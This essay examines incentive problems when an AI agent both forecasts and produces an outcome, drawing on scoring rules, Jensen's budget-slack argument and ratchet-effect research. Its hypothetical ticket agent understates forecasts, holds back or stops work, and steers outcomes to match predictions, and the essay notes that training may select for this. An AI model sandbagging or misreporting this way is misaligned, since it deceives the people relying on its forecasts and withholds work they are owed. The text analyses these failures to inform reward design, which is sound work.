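# Conflicts when an AI agent both forecasts outcomes and is judged on achieving them

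## When the same agent forecasts and acts

People who forecast a result often also have the job of producing it. A sales manager may propose next year's quota and then try to meet it, and a contractor may estimate a completion date and then do the building. AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks by operating other software, can also do both. A company can ask an agent to predict how a piece of work will turn out, let it do the work, and then score it on the result, the prediction, or the gap between them. Depending on the score, the agent can do better by predicting less than it expects, predicting more than it expects, or steering the result towards its prediction.

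The principal is the person or organisation that asks for the forecast, uses it and sets the reward. The forecaster states what the outcome will be, and the actor takes the actions that affect the outcome. Conflicts arise when one agent is both forecaster and actor.

For example, a company might use a software agent to handle customer support. On Monday, the support manager asks the agent how many tickets (customer requests) it will close by Friday evening. The agent privately expects to close 100. The manager is the principal, and the agent is both forecaster and actor. The agent reports a forecast, f, and then closes y tickets. The manager rewards the agent based on how y compares with a target, which may or may not equal f.

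The agent has private information about the coming week, such as how many open tickets are simple password resets, that the manager lacks. It also takes actions the manager can't observe. The manager sees how many tickets the agent closed, but not which ones it left open when it could have closed them.

Either gap alone can cause trouble. Green's *Statistical Decision Theory Requiring Incentives for Information Transfer* models an informed party who reports to a decision maker with different interests and so may not report accurately. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1981), in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, considered an owner who hires a contractor. McCarthy saw no problem if the owner can fully specify and verify the contractor's efforts. The hard case is an owner who does not know the contractor's options, what they cost, or whether the contractor did the work faithfully.

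### Four ways to reward the agent

The forecast the agent should give on Monday depends on what the manager rewards. The numbers below are based on two assumptions: the weekly count usually differs from the agent's estimate by about eight tickets, and extra computing capacity would let the agent close 115 tickets instead of 100.

| The manager rewards | Average reward for an honest 100 | What pays better | Reward then |
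|---|---|---|---|
| y minus f | 0 | Report 70, close 100 | 30 |
| Closeness of y to f (minus the gap) | −8 | Report 60, close 60, stop | 0 |
| y, and a high forecast wins capacity | 100 | Report 130, close 115 | 115 |
| y, and nobody uses the forecast | 100 | Nothing | 100 |

Under the first arrangement, the forecast is also the target. Lowering the forecast f by one ticket raises the agent's reward by one, so the agent does best by reporting the lowest number the manager will accept, here 70. Predicting a worse result than one expects in order to get an easier target is called sandbagging, and in company budgets the margin it creates is called budget slack. The arrangement doesn't weaken the agent's incentive to close tickets, since each extra ticket closed also adds one to the reward, but the manager can't learn from the forecast how many tickets the agent expects to close.

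Rewarding accurate forecasts might solve the problem if the agent could only watch the queue. Because it also works the queue, it can steer, which means acting on the outcome so that it matches the forecast. It can forecast 100 closed tickets, reach 100 at noon on Friday and stop. A forecast of 60 is safer still, because the agent can close the sixtieth ticket on Wednesday and leave the rest. That forecast is exactly right, but the company ends up with 40 fewer closed tickets than if the agent had closed 100.

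In the third arrangement, the manager rewards agents for closed tickets and uses their forecasts to decide which agent gets the spare capacity. The agent now gains by overstating its forecast. It reports 130, receives the capacity, closes 115 and loses nothing for falling 15 short. The capacity helped this queue close 15 more tickets than it otherwise would have, but it might have closed 30 more elsewhere, and the manager has no honest forecasts to compare.

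The fourth arrangement removes the pull in both directions, but it also removes any reason to forecast carefully, because a careful 100 and a random number earn the same reward. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the purpose of scoring a forecaster as encouraging both careful assessment and honesty, and a manager who ignores the forecast encourages neither. Ignoring forecasts is also hard to keep up. If the manager uses old forecasts next month to set a target or share out capacity, an agent whose rewards depend on results that far ahead is back in the first or the third arrangement.

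### Forecast, target, plan and promise

The agent may give a low number on Monday without sandbagging, because the manager's question has more than one honest answer. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online textbook from OTexts, distinguishes three things that businesses often confuse. A forecast is the most accurate prediction that the available information allows, which here is 100 tickets. A goal is what someone would like to happen. The manager may want 120, which becomes the target once the reward depends on it. A plan is the set of actions that would bring the forecast up to the goal, such as handling all the password resets with one script.

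*Learn to Estimate*, in 97 Things Every X Should Know, defines a promise, or commitment, as an undertaking to deliver something specified, at a certain quality, by a certain date. How much to promise depends on how much risk the parties will bear. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes giving a large project a 65% chance of keeping to its stated budget, which was a better chance than the project manager had expected. Asked whether the manager could then quote a lower price, the columnist said yes, but with a higher risk of missing it. On this view, an estimate is a probability curve, and a commitment is a point that someone picks on it.

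Suppose the ticket agent expects to close at least 100 tickets in half of all weeks like this one, and at least 88 in nine weeks out of ten. Then it can honestly forecast 100 tickets and promise 88. McConnell, in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, observes that executives who ask for an "estimate" are often asking for a commitment, or for a plan to meet a target. An agent that answers 88 may be sandbagging, or it may have thought the manager wanted a commitment. The manager cannot tell which unless they said on Monday what the number was for.

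### Scoring a probability

A more exact question is how likely the agent is to close at least 100 tickets by Friday. The answer is a probability forecast. Below, f is the probability the agent states, p is the probability it believes, and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the agent closes at least 100 tickets by Friday and 0 otherwise.

One test of such forecasts is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In an example from the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow on many days, and it snows on 90% of them. Calibration is a fairly weak requirement, because an agent that reaches 100 tickets in half of all weeks can meet it by forecasting 50% every Monday, which doesn't help the manager predict which weeks will succeed.

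The usual measure of accuracy comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters who knew how their office would grade them would start "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of forecasting what they thought would occur. Brier wanted a grade that could not influence them in any undesirable way. The Brier score for a single yes-or-no event is (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. (Brier's own formula gives double this figure because it adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain.) If the agent forecasts a 0.7 probability of reaching 100 tickets and succeeds, its loss is 0.3², or 0.09. If it falls short, its loss is 0.7², or 0.49.

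To see why this grade favours honesty, take the average over both outcomes. With probability p the event happens and the loss is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it does not happen and the loss is f². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p.

Adding and subtracting p² splits this into two parts:

expected loss = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the agent believes. It is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise. An agent that believes 0.5 expects a loss of 0.25 if it reports 0.5 and 0.34 if it reports 0.8. A formula is a proper scoring rule if an honest report gives the best expected score when the forecaster cannot affect the event. Many reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the manager used the absolute difference between f and y, an agent that believed 0.7 would expect a loss of 0.42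 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1.

The manager must also pay in proportion to the score. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, warns against giving a weather forecaster a bonus for passing a threshold, because honest probabilities are then generally no longer the best ones to report.

The second part, p(1 − p), does not contain f, so the agent's forecast cannot change it. It measures how uncertain the event is: 0.25 when p is one half, 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain. MacKay splits the average score over a series of forecasts in a similar way, and describes the "uncertainty" term as one "you can't alter". That holds for a spectator predicting football matches, but the ticket agent can change p by working differently.

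An actor also has more to gain from changing an event's probability than from misreporting it. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, calculates that misstating a probability by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected loss, whatever the true probability is. If the true probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the forecaster reports it perfectly both times, the expected loss rises by 0.07. The ticket agent can reduce its expected loss by lowering its own chance of success. It starts the week at p = 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. The loss falls to 0.09 if the agent slows down until its chance of reaching 100 is 0.1 and honestly reports 0.1, and to zero if it decides to stop at 99 and reports 0.

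Working harder until p reached 0.9 would have earned the same 0.09, because the Brier score treats an event and its absence alike. The score therefore rewards the agent for making the week predictable, whether or not the tickets get closed, and leaving them open is usually easier. A calibration check would not catch this, because every one of those forecasts was honest and, over many weeks, the stated probabilities would match the frequencies. Gneiting and Raftery warn that when two forecasters face different situations, comparing their scores confuses skill with how predictable the situations were. An agent that acts as well as forecasts can choose the predictable situation for itself.

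Research on paying forecasters has long assumed that they cannot influence the event they forecast. McCarthy's 1956 paper, which he summarised in a 1981 letter, is about paying a weatherman for probabilities. The weatherman can run experiments, each at some cost, and the payment should lead him to run the ones his client would have chosen. These experiments change what he knows about the weather but not the weather itself. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that the 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the event. Most later work kept the assumption, often without stating it. An agent that does the work whose outcome it forecasts violates the assumption directly. A forecaster with no other power can also violate it if people change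 what they do on hearing the forecast, and research on performative prediction studies this case.

### What an incentive means for a trained model

The word "gains" fits a language model less easily than a sales manager, because a model earns no salary. The closest thing it has to a reward is a score during training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

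Suppose a developer trains the ticket agent with y minus f as the score. At first its reports vary a little by chance, so it reports 100 in some attempts and 90 in others. If it closes 100 tickets either way, the attempts with a report of 90 score ten points more, and training makes such reports more common. Reports of 80 then score higher still, and after enough rounds the agent reports the lowest number that the scoring accepts. This can happen without the agent intending to mislead the manager. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes the general process as selection, in which training strengthens the computations inside a model that lead to well-scored behaviour. The essay uses "motivation" only as a way to predict what a model will do, and makes no claim about a corresponding mechanism inside it.

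In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to an AI model, so its reports are honest if they reflect those beliefs. For the ticket agent, "privately expects 100" can simply mean that the agent's information, put to its best use, supports an estimate of 100.

An incentive in this sense works only through selection. If a manager writes a bonus rule into the agent's instructions but never retrains it, the agent may still respond to the rule because of what earlier training strengthened. Selection can also happen without reinforcement learning. A company that tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the best score selects for whatever produced that score.

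Knowing what training strengthened is not enough to predict what the agent will do under a new rule. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can come from different motivations, which lead to very different behaviour later. An agent trained on y minus f might have learned a habit of forecasting low ticket counts, or a more general tendency to report whatever number raises its score. In either case it forecasts 70 on Monday. If the manager then starts giving spare capacity to whoever forecasts the most tickets, an agent with the habit will probably still forecast 70, while one with the general tendency may forecast 130.

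## Understated forecasts when the forecast becomes the target

Many companies ask each manager to forecast next year's results, turn the forecast into a budget, and pay a bonus that depends on how the results compare with the budget. This is close to the case of the ticket agent that earns y minus f, and so reports 70 when it expects 100. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), the economist Michael Jensen argued that such bonuses lead managers to misstate what they can achieve and then to distort the results as well. He blamed the bonus formula rather than the budget, and proposed pay that does not depend on the target.

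### Jensen's argument

Jensen assumes that the manager's pay depends on results relative to a budget, that the manager knows more than the superior about what the unit can achieve, and that the manager has some influence over the budget. Such a manager gains from a low budget and can help set one, so Jensen concludes that the manager will propose a budget below what the unit can achieve.

The argument depends on all three conditions. If the support manager paid the ticket agent for closed tickets regardless of the target, the agent would gain nothing by lowering the target to 70. If the manager could judge the queue as well as the agent can, the manager would see that a forecast of 70 was too low. If the manager set the target without asking for a forecast, the agent would have none to understate.

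The result is budget slack. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, note that a manager can overstate costs, which brings the unit more money than it needs, or understate a performance target, which brings higher bonuses or an easier year. Most of the experiments described below use costs. A manager who expects a job to cost $80,000 and asks for $100,000 is creating slack, as is an agent that expects 100 tickets and forecasts 70.

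Superiors learn to expect understated forecasts and adjust them upward, which hurts anyone who forecasts honestly. Suppose the support manager notices that agents report 70 when they expect 100, and scales up every forecast proportionally. An agent that honestly reports 100 then gets a target of 143. Jensen describes this as lying on both sides, which leaves nobody with a reason to estimate the budget accurately.

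One company in Jensen's paper started each year with a profit target based on Wall Street analysts' forecasts. Its division heads responded with forecasts low enough to be safe but not low enough to infuriate the chief executive. Their forecasts never added up to the target, and the better negotiators got a smaller share of the shortfall. Over five years, net income, which determined the bonuses, was the only figure that matched the plan. Revenues and expenses were always at least 10% off.

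A false forecast also does harm when other people plan around it. At a large beverage company, a vice-president of sales greatly underpredicted a quarter's demand to make the prediction easy to beat, and insisted the estimate was accurate. The operations staff believed the estimate, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

These cases show that the behaviour happens and how it works, but not how common it is, because Jensen picked them as illustrations. Jensen knew of no good estimate of the total cost.

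### What a threshold and a cap add

In the typical bonus scheme that Jensen describes, a manager gets no bonus below about 80% of the target, a substantial bonus at 80%, more as results improve, and no further increase beyond about 120%. Schemes rarely pay a fixed amount for each unit above target.

Suppose the support manager adopts such a scheme with a target of 100 tickets. The agent earns nothing for closing fewer than 80. It earns 40 points for closing 80 and one more point for each additional ticket, up to 80 points at 120 tickets. An ordinary week of 100 tickets earns 60 points.

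The agent can also move work between weeks. It can hold back a nearly finished ticket until Monday, or it can close a ticket early with a makeshift fix that it will have to redo, which means two fewer closures the following week. The table shows three kinds of week, each followed by a week in which the agent would normally close 100 tickets. The last column shows the agent's score if the manager gave a flat 0.6 points per ticket.

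| First week | What the agent does | Tickets in the two weeks | Points with threshold and cap | Points at 0.6 per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for 76 | Works normally | 76, then 100 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 105.6 |
| Heading for 76 | Closes 4 with makeshift fixes | 80, then 92 | 40 + 52 = 92 | 103.2 |
| Heading for 65 | Works normally | 65, then 100 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 99 |
| Heading for 65 | Holds back 15 | 50, then 115 | 0 + 75 = 75 | 99 |
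| Heading for 130 | Works normally | 130, then 100 | 80 + 60 = 140 | 138 |
| Heading for 130 | Holds back 10 | 120, then 110 | 80 + 70 = 150 | 138 |

Just below the threshold, the agent gains 32 points by doing work badly, and the company loses four tickets. Jensen describes a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time. They then finished assembling the machines in a warehouse near the customer, at great expense.

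When the threshold is out of reach, further work this week earns nothing, so the agent saves it for a week when it will count. Managers do the same with profits when they write off as many losses as possible in an already bad year. Jensen watched the top managers of one manufacturer announce in September that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which encouraged customers to buy before the year ended. By November they were clearly going to miss their bonus targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

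Above the cap, the agent again has a reason to save work for later. At Ralphs, a grocery chain owned by Kroger, when a quarter beat the budget, some executives put the extra money into various accounts instead of reporting it as income.

The cap also makes a low forecast more damaging. When the reward is y minus f, the agent understates its forecast but still gains from every ticket it closes. With a cap, suppose a low forecast brings the target down to 70, and the threshold and cap move with it. The agent then earns the maximum of 80 points at 84 tickets and gains nothing by closing more. With an honest forecast of 100, it would have earned 60 points for closing 100 tickets, so the low forecast earns it 20 more points for closing 16 fewer tickets.

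### Paying for results alone

Jensen recommends pay that rises in a straight line with results and doesn't depend on the target. He made the same case in a 2001 magazine article, *Corporate budgeting is broken*. Lamb's 2003 summary of that article reduces the advice to the rule that companies should never link pay to budget targets. They can still use the budget for planning. At 0.6 points per ticket, the agent earns 60 points for closing 100 tickets whether the target was 70 or 143, so it gains nothing by lowering its forecast. The last column of the table shows that it also gains nothing by moving tickets between weeks, and that it loses points for makeshift fixes.

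A reward that is a straight line in the outcome y can still encourage understated forecasts. For example, y minus f is a straight line in y, but the agent can raise it by reporting a lower forecast f. To prevent this, the line's slope must be constant, and its position must not depend on anything the agent forecasts. Jensen warns that a company also reintroduces the target if it promotes people for meeting their budgets.

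Managers who accept the principle often want to pay a higher rate for exceptional results. Chrysler did this for its dealers in January 2001. A dealer earned nothing for selling less than about 75% of a monthly target, $150 per car for up to 99%, $250 per car from 100% and $500 per car above 110%. With a target of 100 cars, a dealer who sold 100 in April and 100 in May would earn $50,000, while one who sold 80 and then 120 would earn $72,000. Chrysler's sales fell by 18% that April, while the industry's fell by about 10%. Jensen thought it likely that dealers who saw they would miss the top rate had delayed sales until May, though a dealer quoted in the press mentioned only cutting back on orders.

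#### Do people need targets?

One objection is that targets make people work harder. Jensen quotes a review by the psychologist Edwin Locke, who counted more than 500 studies of goal setting at work. About 90% had positive results, and performance improved by an average of 16% in one survey of studies in real organisations.

Jensen accepts the figures for the sake of argument, but says they omit the losses from gaming. If performance is P under linear pay and P* with demanding targets, the targets are worthwhile only if P* minus those losses is greater than P. Short laboratory studies are unlikely to detect the losses, because participants have little time to find ways round the rules and nobody has to plan around their forecasts.

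Jensen gives little evidence of how much harm understated forecasts do. The best estimate Jensen could find came from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year in the middle of the twentieth century and secretly recorded how much output the lathe operators held back. Roy estimated that ending the practice would raise productivity by 33% to 150%. That range is wide, comes from a single shop, and measures output held back under a capped pay scheme rather than the harm done by false forecasts.

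A laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues, which Jensen also cites, suggests that some people would still report falsely if a company entirely stopped paying for targets but kept using them to motivate people. The subjects reported their own performance. Among those close to the goal, 48% of reports were false when reaching it earned money, and 34.8% were false when it earned nothing. When the experimenters set no goal and asked subjects only to do their best, 14.8% of reports in similar circumstances were false.

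#### Cost and risk

Linear pay can also be expensive. Suppose the company wants a strong incentive and pays 2 points per ticket, with 100 tickets still earning 60 points. A week of 65 tickets then earns minus 10. People with mortgages can't easily accept negative bonuses, but a minimum of zero would bring back the threshold. To keep a 65-ticket week from going below zero, the company must pay 10 extra points every week, regardless of the ticket count.

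Jensen concedes that the more people dislike risk, the flatter the line must be, and a flatter line gives them less reason to work hard. One partial solution is a bonus bank, which pays out each bonus over, say, three years and deducts any negative bonus from the balance. The company must also accept large payments for very high performance. Jensen describes a technical firm that wanted to double its share price in three years but still restored the caps on its bonuses.

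#### Competition for resources

A linear reward removes the reason to understate a forecast but can leave a reason to overstate it. At 0.6 points per ticket, the ticket agent would still forecast 130 to get spare computing capacity.

Charging the agent for computing capacity would help. Jensen prefers to measure performance by economic profit, which subtracts the cost of the capital a unit uses, and the support manager could similarly subtract a charge for capacity from the agent's results. If the capacity would close 30 tickets in another queue, a charge equal to 30 tickets would make this agent turn it down, because it can close only 15 more. But to set that charge, the manager has to know how many tickets the capacity would close in the other queue, and the only source may be the other agent's forecast.

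### Why people leave some slack unclaimed

Jensen's argument shows that managers gain by misreporting, but they may not all misreport as much as they can. Accounting researchers have tested whether they do in experiments on participative budgeting, in which subordinates help set their own budgets.

Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser published an influential experiment of this kind in 2001. As Church and colleagues describe the basic set-up, a subject plays a manager who knows what production will cost and asks headquarters for the money. Headquarters always approves the request, and the manager keeps any money left over. A purely self-interested subject would always request the maximum. Evans and colleagues found that subjects often asked for less, and took this as a sign that people value honesty as well as money.

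But a subject might ask for less because taking everything seems unfair, whether or not it involves a lie. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, separated fairness from honesty by changing the form of the request. Some subjects had to state the project's cost as a fact, while others only proposed how to divide the profit. If a project brings in 200 and costs 80, a subject can keep 70 and leave the superior 50 either by falsely stating a cost of 150 or by simply offering the superior 50, which involves no lie.

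Rankin and colleagues found that stating a fact reduced slack when the subordinate had the final word on the budget, but made no difference when the superior did. They suggested, with some supporting evidence, that subordinates in the second case saw the exchange as a negotiation in which each side looks after itself. Real superiors can usually reject a budget, so this result is closer to Jensen's view of budgeting than the earlier ones were.

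Douthit and Stevens (2015), in *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*, suspected that the result depended on what subordinates knew about the superior's pay. In their experiment, each project brought in 200 experimental dollars and cost between 0 and 200, with every cost equally likely. Only the subordinate saw the cost. The superior could accept or reject the proposal, and neither of them earned anything from a rejected project. Students played 20 rounds with anonymous partners that changed each round. They were paid for one randomly chosen round, at a rate of five experimental dollars to one real dollar.

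The researchers measured slack as a share of the most a subject could claim. In the example above, the subject claims 70 out of a possible 120, or 58%. Subordinates in some groups knew how much money the superior had started with. In a second experiment, no subordinate knew this amount, and the superior also chose the subordinate's salary.

| | Average slack, no cost stated | Average slack, cost stated as fact |
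|---|---|---|
| Superior's starting money known | 56% | 49% |
| Superior's starting money private | 61% | 41% |
| Private, and superior sets the salary | 66% | 51% |

Requiring subordinates to state a cost reduced slack by 20 percentage points when they could not compare their pay with the superior's. When they could compare, it reduced slack by only about 7 points, a difference that was barely distinguishable from chance with 15 subordinates in each group. Douthit and Stevens explain that an honest report gives the superior the entire profit, so a subordinate who can see both sides' pay may see a false report as the way to split the profit fairly.

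Honesty may not explain all of this restraint. Superiors in the first experiment rejected between 22% and 34% of proposals, which gave subordinates a reason not to ask for too much. In the second experiment, superiors were more likely to reject the same offer when it came with a stated cost. Some subordinates may have expected this and lowered their claims out of caution.

#### What weakens honesty

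A small model shows how reluctance to lie could limit slack without removing it. Suppose a person earns b points for each ticket by which they understate a forecast. Let d be the number of tickets they leave out, and suppose the lie causes them discomfort worth ½cd² points, so that large lies feel much worse than small ones. Their net gain is

bd − ½cd²,

which is greatest when d = b/c. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, the person understates the forecast by 10 tickets. Doubling the bonus to 2 points per ticket doubles the understatement to 20. If c is zero, the only limit is what the superior will accept.

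The experiments in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* fit this pattern, since subjects reported less truthfully when incentive pay was stronger. Honest peers made people more truthful, but less so under strong incentives. The audit team's effectiveness had no significant influence.

Sharing the proceeds also makes lying easier. Church and colleagues gave each manager in their experiment an assistant who had no say in the report. Managers reported less honestly when the assistant received part of the slack, whether or not the assistant knew about the lie. The researchers argue that people can tell themselves they are helping a colleague. In a second experiment, managers were more honest if they knew the assistant preferred a truthful report. A bonus shared by a whole team could therefore make its manager's forecasts less honest.

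Some apparent honesty may come from a wish to look honest. In an experiment by Abdel-Rahim, Hales and Stevens (2019), *How Far Will Managers go to Look Like a Good Steward?*, managers received an investor's money, privately observed production costs, chose their own pay and then wrote a report. Managers returned more to the investor when the report accurately showed costs and pay separately than when it showed only a combined figure. When managers could decide what to label as a cost, they labelled part of their pay as production costs and returned no more than with the combined figure. On average, these managers did not regard the relabelling as dishonest, though the investors did.

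In a further experiment, about 70% of managers chose the report they could manipulate over the combined figure, even though the combined figure would have let them keep the money without stating anything false. This choice is easier to explain by a desire to appear trustworthy than by a dislike of lying. If appearing trustworthy was their main motive, what the superior can check matters a good deal. *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit?* (2021) reports that budgets became more honest when the experimenters randomly assigned an information system that revealed more about their honesty.

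A forecast is harder to check than a cost. Subjects in most of these experiments knew the true cost exactly, so reporting any other number was a lie. The ticket agent has only an estimate. If it forecasts 70 closed tickets and closes 100, it can say that the week went unusually well, and one week's results can't disprove that.

### The ratchet effect

A company can base each target on past results instead of forecasts, but people can then keep future targets low by doing less now. This is the ratchet effect, which the economist Martin Weitzman modelled in 1980.

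In the simplest version, each week's target is the previous week's output, and the reward is output minus target. Write the first target as y₀ and the output in week t as yₜ. The total reward over n weeks is

(y₁ − y₀) + (y₂ − y₁) + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁) = yₙ − y₀.

The agent's total score is the last week's output minus the first target, because everything in between cancels out. With a first target of 80, an agent that closes 100 tickets in each of three weeks earns 20, then 0, then 0. An agent that closes 80, 80 and 100 earns 0, 0 and 20. Both finish with 20 points, although the second has closed 40 fewer tickets. If the agent has even a slight preference for less work, it does better to hold back until the final week.

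If the target moves only halfway towards the latest output each week, the effect is weaker but doesn't disappear. An extra ticket in the first of three weeks earns one point immediately, but it raises the second week's target by half a ticket and the third week's by a quarter, so the agent's net gain is a quarter of a point. An extra ticket has a net gain of half a point in the second week and a full point in the last.

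Linear pay can have the same problem if the company moves the line each year in response to results. In Jensen's example, a manager can raise performance by 10% through extra effort that must continue every year. If the company then treats the higher level as normal, the manager works harder indefinitely but receives only one year's reward.

Jensen proposes fixing the lines for several years in advance. Suppose the support manager announces at the start that the targets for three weeks will be 80, 85 and 90. Closing 100 tickets each week now earns 20 + 15 + 10 = 45 points, and closing 80, 80 and 100 earns 0 − 5 + 10 = 5. Each ticket is worth a full point in every week. The plan is hard to keep to, because the company will want to raise the targets if they prove too easy, and people who expect this will hold back anyway. Jensen thought there was no perfect way to adjust the lines as markets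 change.

#### Evidence from companies

Target ratcheting means raising targets after good results. People may respond by holding back, which is called the ratchet effect, but evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of the other. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, tested for ratcheting in budgets and for its effect on discretionary accruals, which are accounting judgements that managers can use to move profit from one year to another. A manager can therefore hold back reported profit without doing less work.

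Earlier studies had found that companies raise targets after a good year but lower them less, or not at all, after a bad one. In LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting*, Wim Van der Stede summarises a survey of bonus practices at 666 entities, which he and three colleagues published in 2014. The survey found that the pattern depended on how well the manager performed. Companies commonly lowered the earnings targets of well-performing managers after a miss and did not readily raise them after a success. For weaker performers, they raised targets after a success and rarely lowered them after a miss.

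Managers of highly profitable units had relatively easy targets, and the researchers found no evidence that good performance made later targets harder to reach. Those managers still benefit somewhat from what they know about their units, so they have less reason to hide a good result.

Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, explain how earlier tests could have found a ratchet effect where none existed. A target can rise and still become easier to meet. Suppose a unit expects to sell 100 machines and has a target of 95. A new product then raises its sales, so it expects to sell 120 next year, and the company raises the target to 110. The target is 15 higher, but it is now 10 below expected sales instead of 5 below, so the manager is not penalized for the good year.

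Matějka and colleagues therefore tested whether good performance made the next target feel harder. They used nine annual surveys of high-level managers and executives from 2011 to 2019. Companies raised targets after good performance, as earlier studies had found. But managers who had performed well then rated their targets as less difficult, the opposite of what the ratchet effect requires. The pattern was stronger where successful managers had more private information about future performance and where companies could make more credible long-term commitments.

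The result relies on managers' own ratings of difficulty, and it applies to senior people who deal with the same company for years. Roy's lathe operators had less reason to trust their employer. Jensen cites workers in that shop who held back because they feared that management would revise the terms if output was high. Together, these findings suggest that raising targets discourages effort mainly when people expect the company to take back everything they gain from a good result.

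Companies can also set targets by looking at other people's results. IESE's *The Tao of target setting* (2015) describes a study by Carmen Aranda, Javier Arellano and Tony Dávila of 376 branches of a travel company over five years. The branches sold the same products and were similar in size, so a supervisor could compare them. If every branch improved, the gain was probably lasting and a higher target made sense, but if only one did, its staff might have made an exceptional effort they could not keep up.

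Such comparisons also weaken the reason to hold back. The 376 branches were divided among 18 regions, with about 21 in each. If the company set each target at the previous year's regional average, an extra sale would raise a branch's own target by only about a twentieth of a sale.

### Which premises hold for an AI agent

The support manager can choose whether to reward the ticket agent relative to a target, so Jensen's first premise need not hold. The other two hold whenever the manager relies on the agent's knowledge of the queue to set the target. The manager can also easily create a threshold by accident. A score of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it puts a threshold and a cap at the same point, so the agent has no reason to close tickets beyond the target.

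Jensen's remedy should be easier to apply to an AI agent than to a person. A developer who trains on the average score doesn't have to compensate the agent for risk, and a score of minus 10 causes nobody financial hardship. The studies of goal setting were done on people, so they give little reason to expect an agent would do worse without a target. Competition for computing capacity would remain a problem.

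Whether the ratchet effect carries over to AI agents depends on how much time the score covers. Suppose each training attempt lasts one week, and the score is the number of tickets closed minus a target of 80. An agent that closes 100 tickets scores 20 and one that closes 80 scores 0, so training reinforces full effort. Now suppose each attempt lasts three weeks, each week's output becomes the next week's target, and training uses the total score. Closing 100, 100 and 100 tickets then scores the same as closing 80, 80 and 100. If the score also includes even a small penalty for computing time, training favours the agent that holds back, because it does less work for the same score.

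Understating a forecast doesn't require such a sequence, because when the score is y minus f, a lower forecast raises it within a single week. Training on short tasks could therefore produce an agent that understates its forecasts but doesn't hold back its work. Selection over longer periods can still happen outside this training, for instance if a company tries several versions of the agent for three months and keeps the one with the highest total reward.

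Targets based on other agents' results would help if the developer scored each agent separately. If the developer trained many copies of one agent on their combined reward, the cancellation would return, since each copy's output would raise the others' targets.

It is unclear whether an AI agent has any equivalent of the human reluctance to lie, the c in the model above. A score of y minus f contains no such term. Earlier training may have given the agent a habit of reporting honestly, though experiments are needed to establish how language models behave in reporting tasks. Such a habit could depend on wording, just as the human subjects were more honest when they had to state a fact than when they proposed a split. But if the developer keeps training the agent on y minus f, the training will tend to weaken the habit.

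## Acting to make a forecast come true

A manager who scores an honest agent only on accuracy gives it a reason to fail, because its expected Brier loss shrinks as failure becomes more certain. That loss is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has an expected loss of 0.25, but it can reduce that to 0.0475 by raising its chance of failure to 95% and forecasting that.

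Choosing another formula doesn't solve this. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, traces the problem to proper scoring rules in general, which give better scores on average when the outcome is closer to certain. That holds for any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure alike. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to Brier's, penalizes the forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is 0.69 for the coin-flip task and 0.20 for near-certain failure.

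A model may act on this incentive even if it was never trained on tasks it could influence. In one case Hudson lists, a developer trains a model on historical questions, whose answers it cannot affect, and then uses it in a setting where it can affect the outcome.

### Stopping, choosing and miscounting

An agent can make its forecasts more accurate by stopping work when it reaches the predicted result, choosing work whose results are easy to predict, or changing how the result is measured.

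In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) examine software projects where a company wants to know when a task will be finished. A worker cannot finish sooner than best effort allows, but can always finish later or hide that the task is done. In one example, a manager predicts the completion time and loses points for the squared error. The worker earns twice the predicted time minus the actual time.

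Suppose the task should take 10 days, with a typical error of two days either way. With an honest prediction and full effort, the worker earns 20 − 10 = 10 points on average and the manager loses 4. If they agree to predict 14 days and the worker takes exactly 14, the worker earns 28 − 14 = 14 and the manager loses nothing. Both are 4 points better off, but the company waits four extra days. The worker and manager have to collude to do this, because a worker acting alone would still gain a point for each day saved, but an AI agent that makes the forecast, does the work and receives both scores can do it alone.

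The table shows how much accuracy the ticket agent gains by stopping work when it reaches its forecast, and what the company loses as a result. Its figures are based on a weekly count that follows a bell curve centered on 100, with an average miss of eight tickets.

| Forecast | What the agent does | Average miss | Average tickets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Works until Friday evening | 8.0 | 100 |
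| 100 | Stops at 100 | 4.0 | 96 |
| 90 | Stops at 90 | 0.8 | 89.2 |
| 80 | Stops at 80 | 0.1 | 79.9 |

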